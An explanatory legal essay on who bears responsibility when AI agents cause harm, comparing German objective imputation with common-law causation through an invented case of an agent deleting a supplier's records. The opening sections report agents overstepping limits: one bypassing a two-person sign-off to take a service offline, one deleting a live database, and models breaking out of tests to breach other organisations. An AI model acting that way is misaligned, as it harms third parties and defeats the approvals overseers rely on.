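# Who is to blame when an AI agent causes harm: developer, deployer, user and model

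## Who is involved when an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that works out the steps needed to reach a goal set by a person, then carries them out using tools such as email, code or payment accounts. When one of those steps harms somebody, several people and companies have usually contributed, and a court has to decide which of them is legally responsible. Courts faced that problem long before AI agents existed, in cases about road accidents, medical mistakes and faulty goods, and lawyers in different countries have developed different methods for solving it. German criminal lawyers use a doctrine called objective imputation, while judges in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, use the concepts of causation and scope of liability.

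In an invented case, a kitchen fitter buys timber from a supplier, and both firms track the orders in the supplier's online database. The fitter uses a purchasing agent bought from a software company, which built it on a large AI laboratory's language model. An employee of the fitter asks the agent to tidy the order list and remove duplicates. The agent treats the supplier's master records as copies of the fitter's list and deletes all of them. The software company had let the agent delete records without requiring a person's approval. The supplier kept no backup, so it can no longer show what it delivered to whom, and it loses about €60,000 in bills that it cannot send.

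*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 public incidents in which an agent failed the people using or encountering it, and some of the harm fell on people who had never used the agent. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 public records from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them the system failed without anyone attacking or tricking it, and 87 of those 92 failures did real harm. The registry includes only incidents that became public, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Blame is hardest to assign in three kinds of case: when an agent oversteps an ordinary task, as in the supplier case; when a model under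 test breaks into a stranger's systems; and when a wrongdoer misuses an agent or tricks it into doing harm.

### The roles and what each one controls

A model is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data. A language model takes in text and puts out text, and cannot delete anything by itself. An agent is a model plus everything that lets its output have effects. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, lists the other parts, including instructions, memory, tools, and controls such as access limits and human approvals. In the supplier case, the model's delete command erased records because somebody had connected that command to a live database.

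Three kinds of people or companies stand behind the agent.

| Role | Who it is | In the supplier case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that trains the model and releases it or tests it | The AI laboratory | Training, testing before release, warnings about known weaknesses |
| Deployer | The organisation that builds the model into a product or service and gives it tools and permissions | The software company | Instructions, tools, permissions, and the points where the agent must stop and ask |
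| User | The person or business that gives the agent its task | The kitchen fitter, through its employee | The task, and how closely anyone watches the work |

The deployer and the user are both responsible for supervision. IMDA describes settings that range from a person reviewing and approving every action to the agent running alone, where a person may check the results afterwards. It advises firms to require approval before irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting data. The software company in the supplier case chose not to require approval. That choice limits what anyone can fairly expect of the employee, because a person can stop only what the product lets them see in time. Wang and colleagues likewise found that what people could know, stop or undo in the incidents they studied depended on how the deployer had set up the agent as well as on the model.

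The parties differ in what they know as well as in what they control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which developers know their models' limits and common failures but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users understand their own business best but may never hear about weaknesses that someone earlier in the chain has already found. Each party can truthfully say that it lacked information another party had.

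The last party in the chain is whoever suffers the harm. Reed and colleagues use the word "recipient" for a person who experiences the AI's action without having had any part in producing it, and the supplier is close to that. But the victim can also be someone who chose the agent. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a founder who was using it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a patient who does not know that the hospital is using AI. A fair rule has to take into account that the driver had some say over the risk while the patient had none.

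One company often fills more than one role. A firm that builds an agent and has its own staff use it is both deployer and user, as Amazon was with Kiro. In a laboratory's internal test, the developer usually also supplies the tools and sets the task, so it fills all three roles. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and breached other organisations. No separate deployer or customer was involved.

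The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" to mean the business that puts an AI system to use, so under the Act the kitchen fitter would be the deployer. The software company would be a "system provider" and the laboratory a "model provider", in the terms *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses for the Act's roles.

### Why the but-for test is not enough

Courts usually begin with factual cause, which they ordinarily decide with the but-for test. Under this test, a person's act or failure to act is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, English law usually holds people liable only for losses that pass this test, and a later act by somebody else can still break the link between their conduct and the loss.

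In the supplier case, everyone involved is a cause of the harm, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. The agent would not exist without the laboratory's model. The records would still exist if the software company had withheld the right to delete, if the employee had tidied the list by hand, or if the fitter had never bought the product. The supplier is also a cause of its own loss, since with a backup it would have lost only an hour of work. So are the manager who signed the software contract and the colleague whose double entries made the tidying necessary.

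The test still rules out people whose mistakes made no difference. Suppose the fitter had carelessly skipped a staff training course that did not cover deletions. The records would have been deleted anyway. In rare cases the test rules out too many people. If two agents working for different customers delete the same records at the same moment, each customer can say that the records would have been lost even without its own agent, and courts need a special rule to stop both from escaping responsibility.

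The but-for test does not distinguish between the remaining causes. The laboratory that trained a general-purpose model, the company that let an agent delete without asking, and the colleague with the double entries all count equally as causes. If being a cause were enough for blame, anyone who sold a useful tool would be responsible for everything others did with it.

Public arguments often blame a single party. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes two such habits. One treats the AI as a mere tool and blames the person who gave the instruction, while the other treats its output as a product and blames the company that built it. Yao thinks both overlook how these harms develop step by step, as a person gives an instruction and the system chooses how to carry it out. The model is certainly a factual cause, but it cannot be sued, at least in England. A draft legal statement that the law firm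 Pinsent Masons discussed in early 2026 starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law. In California, a statute known as AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

So courts need a second test, one that picks out from the many causes the people whose doing the harm is.

### What "blame" runs together

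The question of who is to blame for the lost records may mean any of four things, and the answers can be different people.

Factual cause is the matter of the but-for test, and the answer here is nearly everyone.

The second test is attribution, which decides whether the harm counts as a particular person's doing. In German doctrine, this depends on whether the person created a legally disapproved risk and whether that risk became the harm. Common-law courts ask a similar question about the scope of liability. The colleague with the double entries is not a candidate. The software company is the obvious one, because the supplier suffered exactly the kind of harm that makes an unchecked power to delete dangerous.

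Personal culpability depends on whether a person meant the harm, or should have seen it coming and did not. Someone can have a bad state of mind without the harm being attributable to them. Suppose the fitter's employee dislikes the supplier and privately hopes the agent will make a mess of the supplier's records, but gives the agent an ordinary instruction. The hope is ugly, but it makes the instruction no more dangerous than the same words from a friendly colleague, so it is no reason to attribute the deletion to the employee.

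Who pays is another separate question, because the law sometimes makes people pay who did nothing wrong. In England and the United States, an employer generally pays for the carelessness of employees at work, so a claim over the employee's instruction would in practice go to the fitter. Under product liability rules, a producer may have to pay even if nobody proves it was careless, and Pinsent Masons notes that such strict liability might apply to AI harms. Contracts can also change who pays. IMDA tells firms to agree in writing with their outside suppliers who has which obligations. A clause between the fitter and the software company could therefore determine which of them ultimately pays the €60,000, although it would not normally bind the timber supplier, who never signed it.

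Academic writers differ slightly on how causation relates to legal liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a 2023 framework, treats causal responsibility as a necessary condition of legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The employer example shows how both can be nearly right, since somebody's conduct must have caused the loss but the person who pays may be someone else.

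### Criminal courts and civil courts

Which of these matters most depends on the kind of court. A criminal court decides whether the state may punish a particular person. A civil court hearing a tort claim (a claim for compensation for a wrong that does not depend on a contract) decides whether the victim or somebody else bears the loss. Objective imputation belongs mainly to criminal law, but most lawsuits over AI are civil.

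Personal culpability weighs more heavily in a criminal trial, and many offences require intent. Under the German Criminal Code, unlawfully deleting other people's data is an offence only if it is deliberate. Nobody meant for the supplier's records to be deleted, so a German prosecutor could not charge anyone with that offence. Negligent killing is a crime in Germany, however, so a prosecutor could bring charges if a hospital's agent wiped an allergy warning and a patient died as a result. The prosecutor would have to charge a person, such as an engineer or a manager, because companies cannot be criminally punished in Germany, though they can face administrative fines. English and American prosecutors can also charge companies.

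Tort liability usually requires only carelessness, and sometimes not even that. The defendants are usually companies. Unlike criminal guilt, civil liability for a loss can also be divided, so the missing backup might reduce what the supplier recovers without defeating its claim.

The standard of proof also differs between criminal and civil cases. In England and the United States, a criminal court must be sure of guilt, or satisfied of it beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant generally only has to show that their account is more likely true than not. The difference is smaller in Germany, where civil judges must also generally be convinced of the facts, to a degree of certainty that leaves no serious practical doubt.

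The supplier's main difficulty may be proof. Lawyers disagree about how far the existing rules can cope with AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. Its overall theme, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), is that established English principles are sufficient. Herbosch takes a similar view of tort law, with some targeted changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expresses more doubt, because harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk.

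The supplier case suggests that each side has a point about a different defendant. The evidence against the software company is easy to get. Yao would make a log of the agent's steps the main evidence in such cases, and here the log should show the delete command and no request for approval. The company could still argue that the employee would have clicked "approve" without reading, and a court would have to judge how likely that was. In a claim against the laboratory, the supplier would have to show that better training or testing would have prevented this particular deletion, which the log cannot show. Herbosch compares the problem to medical negligence, where a court may have to decide whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Courts do decide such cases, usually with the help of experts and the patient's records. The supplier would need the laboratory's test results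 for the same purpose.

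## What does the doctrine of objective imputation ask?

Objective imputation (*objektive Zurechnung*) is the test German criminal lawyers use to decide whose doing a harm is. *Der objektive Unrechtstatbestand*, Hefendehl's (2023) lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, gives the example of selling a murder weapon. The sale is a factual cause of the death, but hardly anyone would call the death the seller's work. A judge may do so only if the seller created a legally disapproved risk (a danger greater than the law allows) and the death resulted from that same risk. The doctrine is called "objective" because the judge considers what the person did and how dangerous it was before considering their intentions.

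### Where it comes from and who uses it

In 1927 the legal philosopher Karl Larenz searched Hegel's writings for a way to separate a person's own deed from accident. He thought Hegel had tied responsibility too closely to what a person actually knew, which excluded carelessness. Larenz asked instead what a sensible person in the same position could have foreseen. Three years later Richard Honig brought the idea into criminal law. He distinguished finding a causal link from judging whether it matters in law, and argued that it matters only if a person could have used such conduct to bring about the harm.

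The modern doctrine dates from Claus Roxin's 1970 essay in a volume honouring Honig. Leu (2022), in *Kritik der objektiven Zurechnung*, a doctoral thesis from Bern, finds the essay less original than its fame suggests. Karl Engisch had distinguished the creation of a danger from its realisation soon after Honig wrote, and the two-part formula in today's textbooks comes from Hans-Joachim Rudolphi, not Roxin.

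Günther Jakobs developed a rival version based on social roles, in which people answer for harm only when they fall short of what their role demands. His best-known example is a biology student working as a waiter who recognises a poisonous fruit in a salad from his studies and serves it anyway. A waiter's role does not include spotting rare poisons, so Jakobs would not attribute the guest's death to the student, though he would punish him for failing to help. Most German scholars disagree and take into account any special knowledge the person has.

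Both versions spread beyond Germany. Jakobs has a large following in Spain and Latin America, and Goeckenjan's *Revision der Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung* (2017) refers to writing on the doctrine from Latin America, China, Poland and Finland.

German courts have only partly adopted the scholars' doctrine. According to Hefendehl, they apply objective imputation to negligent crimes but not to intentional crimes committed by a positive act. For those, they rely on the intent requirement instead. The causal link is an element of the crime, so the accused's intent must cover it, and a wildly unexpected link falls outside that intent. Swiss practice leans the same way. Leu counts four leading decisions in which the Swiss Federal Court used the term "objective imputation", and three of them concerned negligence.

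The split matters less for AI agents, because in most incidents nobody wanted the harm and any criminal charge would be for negligence. Goeckenjan notes that neither courts nor scholars dispute that negligence law needs a limit beyond causation. Kızılırmak's *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also concentrates on the negligence of the person behind the machine.

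### The steps of the test

A judge first decides whether the act was a factual cause of the harm, usually by checking whether the harm would have happened without it (the but-for test). German lawyers keep this question of fact strictly separate from the later steps, and views about fairness can't change the answer. Someone who escapes responsibility at a later step is still a factual cause of the harm.

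Next, the accused must have created a disapproved risk, which Hefendehl breaks down into four points. The conduct must endanger what the offence protects, so that the harm was foreseeable. The danger must be new, or greater than the one already there. The law must not tolerate it. And it must not fall wholly within someone else's area of responsibility, as it does when an adult knowingly takes a drug and dies of it, because that person's free act can mean that the death is not attributed to the dealer. The judge assesses all this as of the time of the act, using what a sensible observer would have known plus anything else the accused knew. An engineer who has watched a model wipe a test database is therefore judged with that knowledge, even if an average engineer would not have had it.

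Finally, the judge asks whether this risk is the one that became real in the harm. The victim may instead have died from another danger or from an ordinary hazard of life.

Leu reports a common complaint that this short formula gives little help in actual cases. Lawyers mostly work with a set of standard situations in which they refuse to attribute the harm.

The doctrine does not attribute a harm to someone who only reduced the risk. A is about to throw a brick at B's head when C grabs A's arm, and the brick hits B's shoulder instead. C is a factual cause of the bruised shoulder, but the injury is not attributed to C, who only made B's position better. An administrator who cuts off a runaway agent, leaving a customer with half a folder instead of none, is in much the same position.

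The exception covers only people who reduce an existing danger. A rescuer who injures a small child by throwing it from a burning house into a neighbour's arms has replaced one danger with another. Hefendehl would attribute the injury to the rescuer, though the separate defence of necessity may justify that conduct. Goeckenjan goes further and denies that risk reduction belongs under objective imputation at all.

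T persuades her rich aunt to take a flight, hoping that the plane will crash, and it does. The law allows people to fly and to recommend flying, so T has created only a permitted risk, not a disapproved one, whatever she hoped. *Objektive Zurechnung* (Kunovic, Schäfer and Wache, 2024) gives ordinary driving and selling sharp knives as further examples, even where a death is foreseeable.

A risk can be legally disapproved even if its probability is low. In a case that reached the German Federal Court of Justice, a man with HIV had unprotected sex with a partner who did not know of his infection. The estimated chance of passing it on was 1 in 769, and scholars disagreed about whether that was high enough to count as a disapproved risk. Goeckenjan concludes that the law decides by weighing the conduct, not by the probability figure. A deployer therefore can't establish that a risk was permitted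 by showing that its agent goes wrong only once in a thousand tasks.

Under objective imputation, a person does not answer for a harm that comes about through a freak course of events. Suppose a gunman wounds his victim, and the ambulance crashes on the way to hospital, though not because it was hurrying. The gunman is a cause of the death, since without the shot the victim would not have been in the ambulance. But a traffic accident is not one of the dangers of a bullet wound, so he answers only for what the shot itself did or might have done. Hefendehl contrasts this with the case of an asylum seeker in Guben who fled from an armed group of skinheads, jumped through a closed glass door and bled to death. Jumping was an understandable reaction to the threat, so the death was attributable to the pursuers.

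**The harm must be of a kind that the broken rule was meant to prevent.** Suppose a driver runs a red light and, two junctions later, while driving correctly, hits a pedestrian who steps into the road without warning. Had he stopped at the light, he would not have been there at that moment. But traffic lights exist to keep junctions safe, not to delay drivers, so the collision is not attributed to his running the light. Similarly, if a software company broke a duty to tell people that they were dealing with an AI, that breach would not make it answerable for records that its agent deleted, because the duty protects people against deception, not against data loss.

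The purpose of a rule can be hard to determine. In one case a driver was doing 140 km/h on a road with a limit of 100 when another car pulled out 35 metres in front of him. Even at 100 he could not have stopped in time, but he would have reached the spot 0.3 seconds later, after the other car had cleared his lane. The Federal Court of Justice attributed the collision to him, reasoning that speed limits also serve to make narrow escapes possible. Hefendehl finds this baffling, because he thinks a speed limit protects others only by giving drivers time to recognise danger.

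### The lorry and the cyclist

The hardest dispute is about people who were careless but might have caused the same harm even if they had been careful. Lawyers call this the problem of lawful alternative conduct, and the standard case is the Federal Court of Justice's 1957 decision BGHSt 11, 1.

A lorry driver overtook a cyclist at about 25 km/h and left a gap of 75 centimetres, where the traffic rules required at least a metre and a half. The cyclist fell under the rear wheels of the trailer and died at once. He turned out to have a blood alcohol level of nearly 0.2 per cent. He had not noticed the lorry at first, then panicked and swerved left. An expert concluded that the accident would probably have happened in the same way even if the driver had kept the proper distance.

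The court refused to attribute the death to the driver, and most German scholars agree. On this view, which can be called the avoidability theory, a harm is the careless person's doing only if careful conduct would have prevented it. This must be proved to the strict criminal standard, which a Universität Tübingen (2025) worksheet for law students describes as a probability bordering on certainty. If concrete circumstances make it possible that the harm would have occurred anyway, the accused is cleared, because a criminal court must resolve doubts in the accused's favour.

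Under Roxin's risk-increase theory, it is enough that the careless conduct raised the risk of the harm. Passing at 75 centimetres made a fatal fall more likely than passing at a metre and a half, so the death is attributable to the driver. The accused is still cleared if the harm would certainly have happened anyway, or if it is doubtful whether the carelessness raised the risk.

Hefendehl sets out several objections to Roxin, with the replies. One objection is that Roxin gets round the rule that doubts favour the accused. His supporters answer that the rule concerns doubts about facts, while the kind of link required between carelessness and harm is a question of law. They add that nobody can divide a risk into lawful and unlawful parts. In their view, a driver who comes too close creates a single danger that is forbidden as a whole, and that danger killed the cyclist.

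Opponents also say that the theory turns offences of causing harm into offences of causing danger. Supporters reply that a harm must still occur, and that attributing a harm to someone always depends on a danger that person created. The objection based on the wording of the law seems harder to answer. The German Criminal Code punishes a person who causes death "through negligence", which is an odd way to describe a death that careful driving might not have prevented. There is also a practical worry that judges have no standard for deciding when conduct has measurably raised a risk.

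The Tübingen worksheet notes that the avoidability theory has also been criticized for narrowing negligence too far, because one often cannot rule out that the harm would have happened even if the defendant had been careful. The more unpredictable the victim or the software, the more easily a careless defendant can raise that doubt.

### A missing confirmation step that would have stopped 7 in 10

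AI agents make the dispute more pressing because the usual safeguard against their mistakes is a person who may not be paying attention. A criminal trial needs a graver result than lost data, so suppose a patient dies in the earlier hospital example. The agent deletes an allergy warning that it has mistaken for a duplicate entry, and a doctor then prescribes the drug, which kills the patient. The engineer who set up the agent had left out the step requiring a nurse to confirm each deletion, and a prosecutor charges the engineer with negligent killing. Tests show that nurses who are asked to confirm such deletions stop 7 in 10 and approve the other 3.

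Under the avoidability theory, the engineer is acquitted. The step would have had a 70 per cent chance of saving this patient, far short of the required probability bordering on certainty. The judge must therefore assume, in the engineer's favour, that this was one of the three deletions a nurse would have let through. German law has no offence of attempted negligent killing, so the engineer cannot be convicted of an attempt either.

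Under the risk-increase theory, the death is attributable to the engineer because omitting the step raised the share of such deletions that go through from 3 in 10 to all 10. The judge can convict if the other elements of negligence are also present, such as the engineer's personal ability to foresee the danger.

Other test results would have led to these outcomes:

| What the confirmation step would have stopped | Avoidability theory | Risk-increase theory |
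|---|---|---|
| Practically every such deletion | Conviction possible | Conviction possible |
| 7 in 10 | Acquittal | Conviction possible |
| 1 in 10 | Acquittal | Conviction possible, if the difference is certain |
| None | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| Nobody can say whether it would have stopped any | Acquittal | Acquittal |

If ten such engineers at ten hospitals each omitted the step and a patient died at each, the step would have saved about seven of the patients, assuming the tests are right, but nobody could say which seven. Judges who follow the avoidability theory would acquit all ten engineers, while those who follow Roxin would convict all ten, including about three whose omission made no difference. I think the real dispute is whether it is worse to acquit the seven or to convict the three. Criminal law usually prefers letting the guilty go to punishing the innocent, which favours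 the courts' position.

Much depends on what care required of the engineer. If it required withholding the power to delete altogether, and not merely adding a confirmation step, the warning would certainly have survived, and both theories allow a conviction. A sensible prosecutor would therefore argue about what care required before arguing about how likely it was to have saved the warning.

A judge also has to decide how careful to assume the nurse would have been. *Die Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung und ihre Anwendung*, an article in a German journal for law students, deals with a ward doctor who failed to inform a senior doctor in time. If the senior doctor might have done nothing even when properly informed, the outcome is not attributable to the ward doctor. That approach favors the engineer when nurses are careless.

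Hefendehl reasons differently about two people who independently put a fatal dose of poison in the same glass. Each could argue that the victim would have died anyway, but Hefendehl rejects this excuse because people must be able to rely on others to obey the law. The judge therefore has to imagine that the other poisoner acted lawfully. A prosecutor could similarly ask the judge to imagine a nurse who reads what she confirms. But the ward doctor's case is the closer parallel, because the confirmation step could have worked only through the nurse's actual decision.

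Under both theories, it is no defence that others did the same thing without causing harm. A lorry driver once took a bend too fast, and a concrete slab flew off and killed a pedestrian. Other lorries had taken the bend at the same speed without mishap, but this did not excuse him, because the slab would have stayed in place at walking pace. Likewise, the engineer is not excused because many agents run without a confirmation step and have never hurt anyone.

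### The whole test applied to the supplier case

To apply the test to the timber supplier's lost records, suppose that careless deletion were a crime and that the accused is the product manager at the software company who decided that the agent could delete without asking.

The manager's decision is a factual cause of the loss, and it created a new risk to the supplier's records. Anyone who builds such products can foresee that an agent will sometimes misjudge what is a duplicate. Whether the risk was legally disapproved is a matter of judgement, but the case against the manager is strong. The deletion could not be undone, the records belonged to an outsider who had agreed to nothing, and requiring approval would have taken only a few seconds. IMDA's advice to require approval before permanent deletions does not bind anyone in Germany, but it is some evidence of what careful firms do.

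The risk then led to the harm in an ordinary way. Mistaking originals for copies is a foreseeable error for an agent, and approval steps are meant to prevent mistaken deletions. The last test, the lawful alternative, is whether an approval step would have prevented the loss. If the employee would almost certainly have noticed the supplier's name on the screen and refused, the loss is imputed to the manager under either theory. If employees stop only 7 in 10 such deletions, the loss is imputed to the manager under Roxin's theory but not under the courts' approach.

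Most of the others are ruled out earlier in the test. The employee gave an everyday instruction, and unless she knew that the agent could reach the supplier's records, a sensible observer in her place would have seen no danger to them. The colleague who made the double entries may have been sloppy, but the point of keeping an order list tidy is to get the right timber delivered, so the loss lies outside the purpose of any duty the colleague broke. The engineers who trained the model are the difficult case. They knew that language models make mistakes, and whether the harm can be imputed to them depends on how far the law permits releasing an imperfect model.

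The supplier was careless not to keep a backup, but this does not help the manager much, because the supplier never knowingly accepted the risk that a customer's software would erase its files.

### Objections to the doctrine

Critics have long complained that objective imputation is a bundle of topics rather than one theory. Bernd Schünemann, a pupil of Roxin's, compared it to a giant octopus whose tentacles reach into ever more areas, and Eric Hilgendorf called it a kind of junk room for unsolved problems. The complaint has some merit. A deflected brick, a crashed ambulance and a drunk cyclist have little in common except that somebody was a cause of the harm and, on the prevailing view, should not be held responsible for it. Supporters reply that the two-part formula unites the topics. Leu's survey suggests that the formula does this only loosely, because several topics have acquired their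 own criteria and scholars still disagree about which part of the formula some of them belong to.

Wolfgang Frisch makes a more precise version of the complaint. He argues that whether someone created a disapproved risk is a question about whether the conduct was forbidden, and that lawyers should settle it before they ask about the harm. Roxin regards this as a quarrel over terminology, and as far as the accused is concerned he is largely right, since the niece goes free wherever in the analysis the judge stops. Frisch accepts that nobody is responsible for a harm unless they created a disapproved risk and the harm resulted from that risk.

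Other critics think the doctrine superfluous because negligence and intent already cover what it tests. For negligence the overlap is nearly complete, and the remaining disagreement is about labels. Being careless means creating a risk that the law disapproves of, and Roxin agrees that a judge who has found such a risk and its realisation needs no separate proof that a duty of care was breached.

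The objection is stronger for intentional crimes. T, who sent her aunt on the flight, had no control over the plane, and a court can say that she hoped for the death without intending it. Critics add that the test is not truly objective, since judges take the accused's special knowledge into account. Many supporters concede this but don't consider it a serious problem.

But intent does not settle every case. Leu describes a Swiss prosecution of people who had transported about 70 grams of cocaine to destroy it. They knew what they were carrying and meant to carry it, so a test of intent would not have cleared them. The Federal Court upheld their acquittal on the ground of permitted risk and saw no reason to limit that principle to negligence. Goeckenjan concludes that in intentional crimes judges should ask whether the law exceptionally permitted the risk, without having to establish a disapproved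 risk each time.

The remaining objection is that the doctrine is vague, because "disapproved" means whatever the judge disapproves of. Goeckenjan proposes relying first on limits set by law. This works well for road traffic, where the court that tried the lorry driver could look up the metre-and-a-half passing distance. But a court trying the hospital's engineer would find no comparable figure for confirmation steps, and would have to work out for itself what care required.

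## When does someone else's free act end responsibility?

A defendant in an agent case can almost always point to somebody else. The engineer who left out the hospital's confirmation step could point to the doctor, who prescribed the drug without asking the patient about allergies. The software company in the supplier case could point to the employee who gave the instruction. German criminal judges usually stop attributing a harm to the person who acted earlier if it resulted from someone else's free act, meaning a deliberate, informed and uncoerced act by someone who can be held responsible for it. The doctor's forgetfulness would not normally qualify, because it was not deliberate.

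### Why a free act is a boundary

The underlying idea is that people answer for their own choices. Hefendehl traces it to the German constitution, which guarantees a general freedom of action. That freedom includes doing things that are bad for oneself, so a prosecutor can't treat the resulting harm as an offence by whoever made the choice possible. Kunovic and colleagues add that the offences of killing and injuring protect people from others, not from themselves.

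When the free act hurts a third person, the reason is slightly different. Criminal guilt is individual, and Kızılırmak notes that under German law nobody can be an accomplice to a negligent crime. A careless person therefore answers only for their own carelessness, not for the guilt of someone who later exploits it.

The boundary can make the outcome depend on luck. In one of Hefendehl's cases, a woman hits her husband with a frying pan, meaning to kill him, and another person then kills him. The death is not attributable to the wife, though it would have been if he had died of the blow. Hefendehl accepts that this looks odd, but points out that a court can still convict her of attempted homicide and need not give her a lighter sentence for it. A court can't convict a careless engineer of an attempt, so whether someone else's act was free may decide whether the engineer is convicted at all.

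### What makes an act free

An act is free if the person had the capacity to decide, knew the risk and was not under coercion. Lawyers disagree about how strictly to apply this when people endanger themselves. Some say the choice was not free if mental illness, heavy drunkenness, immaturity or a serious threat would have excused the person for hurting somebody else instead. Others ask whether the person could validly have consented to someone else doing the same thing to them. This test is harder to pass, since deception or a serious mistake makes consent invalid.

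The two tests often give the same result. Hefendehl describes a boy of 16 who buys two ecstasy tablets from a dealer in a nightclub, swallows them with a vodka drink and dies. He had taken the drug before, knew the risk as well as the dealer did, and had about 0.1 per cent alcohol in his blood. Hefendehl concludes that the boy acted freely under either test, so his death is not attributable to the dealer, though selling the tablets remains a drug offence.

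The tests give different answers when somebody has misled the victim. Suppose a diabetic patient lets an AI agent control her insulin pump because the seller has told her that it can't exceed her doctor's limit. The seller knows that it can, and she dies of an overdose. The first test would treat her choice as free because she was a sane and sober adult, but the consent test would not, because the seller deceived her. Lawyers who prefer the first test can still attribute the death to the seller, but they have to rely on the seller's superior knowledge.

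The victim must also have controlled the act that did the harm. A person who drinks poison through a straw has that control, but a person who lets someone else inject it does not. The Federal Court of Justice applied this distinction to an illegal race between two cars that killed a passenger when his car overturned. The lower court had wanted to treat the passenger like someone who endangers himself, because he belonged to the racing scene and might just as easily have been driving that day. The Federal Court disagreed, holding that only the drivers had control and that both were guilty of negligent killing.

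In these cases, Roxin would treat passengers like drivers only when the harm results from the risk the passenger accepted, and the passenger understood that risk and is as responsible for it as the driver. Hefendehl also favours this approach, because chance often determines whether a case looks like endangering oneself or like accepting a danger from others.

The patient with the insulin pump resembles the passenger more than the driver, because she switched the agent on but it set the dose while she slept. Under the court's approach, the company could probably not plead self-endangerment even if it had told her everything. Roxin's approach would give the company a defence if she understood the danger as well as it did, but few patients could.

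### The heroin syringe case

The leading decision on self-endangerment (a person's free and informed choice to run a risk to themselves) is BGHSt 32, 262, from February 1984. A man met an acquaintance who had heroin and suggested they take it together. The acquaintance couldn't get syringes himself, so the man bought some. The acquaintance prepared the heroin, each of them injected himself, and the acquaintance died.

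A regional court convicted the man of negligent killing. He had supplied the syringe, which satisfied the but-for test, and anyone could foresee that heroin might kill. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction. According to the headnote in JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1984/2/14 1StR808/83* (1984), an entry in an Austrian legal database, the offences of killing and injuring do not apply when a person freely chooses to endanger themselves, acts on that choice, and is harmed by the risk they knowingly took. Anyone who merely prompts, enables or encourages the act is not guilty of those offences.

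Under German law, a person can be an accomplice only to someone else's offence. A person who risks only their own life commits no homicide, so anyone who helps them is taking part in something that is not an offence. A 2003 judgment published by the online journal HRRS restates this point. Since deliberate help goes unpunished, it would be contradictory to punish careless help. A 2009 judgment, also in HRRS, gives this as the reason for the rule. English judges later reached the same result on almost the same facts, through the law of causation.

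### What undoes the freedom

The 2009 judgment also sets a limit. A man handed over heroin that he had mistaken for cocaine, and the person who took it died. The victim had chosen the risk of taking cocaine, so he had not freely chosen the risk that killed him. The supplier did not know about the mix-up either, but he could have been more careful. The same reasoning would apply to a company that, through careless testing, wrongly believes its agent to be safe and passes that belief on to its customers. The company can't use their free choice as a defence, because its carelessness kept them from knowing the risk they were taking.

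The case against the helper is even stronger if the helper knows more than the victim. In Hefendehl's example, a seller knows that the drug is contaminated and the buyer does not. Under a Federal Court judgment on assisted dying in HRRS, the helper likewise becomes liable once he understands the risk better than the person taking it. This is the most important exception for AI agents because of the gap in knowledge between developers and users.

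A person can also keep a special duty to protect someone who freely chose to take a risk. In a case from August 2015, a host put out a bottle of a chemical that some people take as a drug. A guest drank it undiluted and collapsed, and the host did not call for help. The court held, in a judgment printed in HRRS, that the host still had a duty to save the guest, even though the guest had freely endangered himself. It added that the more likely and the more serious the harm, the more the law requires of the person in charge of the source of danger. A company that watches a customer's agent through a live dashboard might owe a similar duty once it sees that someone's life is at risk.

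Rescuers are a further exception. In one case an arsonist set fire to a house at night, and a passer-by who ran in to look for people upstairs died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Although he went in voluntarily, the Federal Court of Justice attributed his death to the arsonist, who had given him an understandable reason to take the risk. The arsonist would not have been responsible for the death if the rescue had been pointless from the start or wildly out of proportion to the danger. By the same reasoning, if a technician is hurt climbing into a machine to stop a runaway agent, the person whose carelessness set it running is still responsible for the injury.

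Finally, a legislature can override this rule. German drug law punishes anyone who recklessly causes a death by supplying drugs, and the court held in BGH (2000) that the user's self-endangerment does not prevent the death from being attributed to the supplier under that provision. A legislature could make a similar exception for particular uses of AI.

### The principle of trust

Most later acts in agent cases are careless rather than deliberate, but an earlier party can still argue that they were entitled to expect others to do their part properly. German lawyers call this the principle of trust. It comes from road traffic, where a driver with the right of way may cross a junction at a reasonable speed without first making sure that everyone on the side road will stop. Judges later extended it to people who divide work between them. In 1979, for example, the Federal Court of Justice held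 that an anaesthetist may rely on the surgeon to coordinate their work properly.

Kızılırmak applies the principle to the companies that build AI systems. A carmaker may rely on its chip supplier after reasonable tests, but it may not sell the finished car without checking it. Developers who build on open-source code have less to rely on, because the strangers who wrote it never agreed on who would check what. The same goes for a company that adapts another company's language model. If both companies were careless, neither escapes responsibility by showing that proper care by the other would have prevented the harm.

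Inside a company, a manager may rely on staff only after choosing, instructing and supervising them properly. People who have broken a safety rule also can't count on others to make up for it. The hospital engineer's argument about the doctor therefore fails, because an engineer who leaves out the confirmation step can't rely on the doctor to discover what the record no longer shows.

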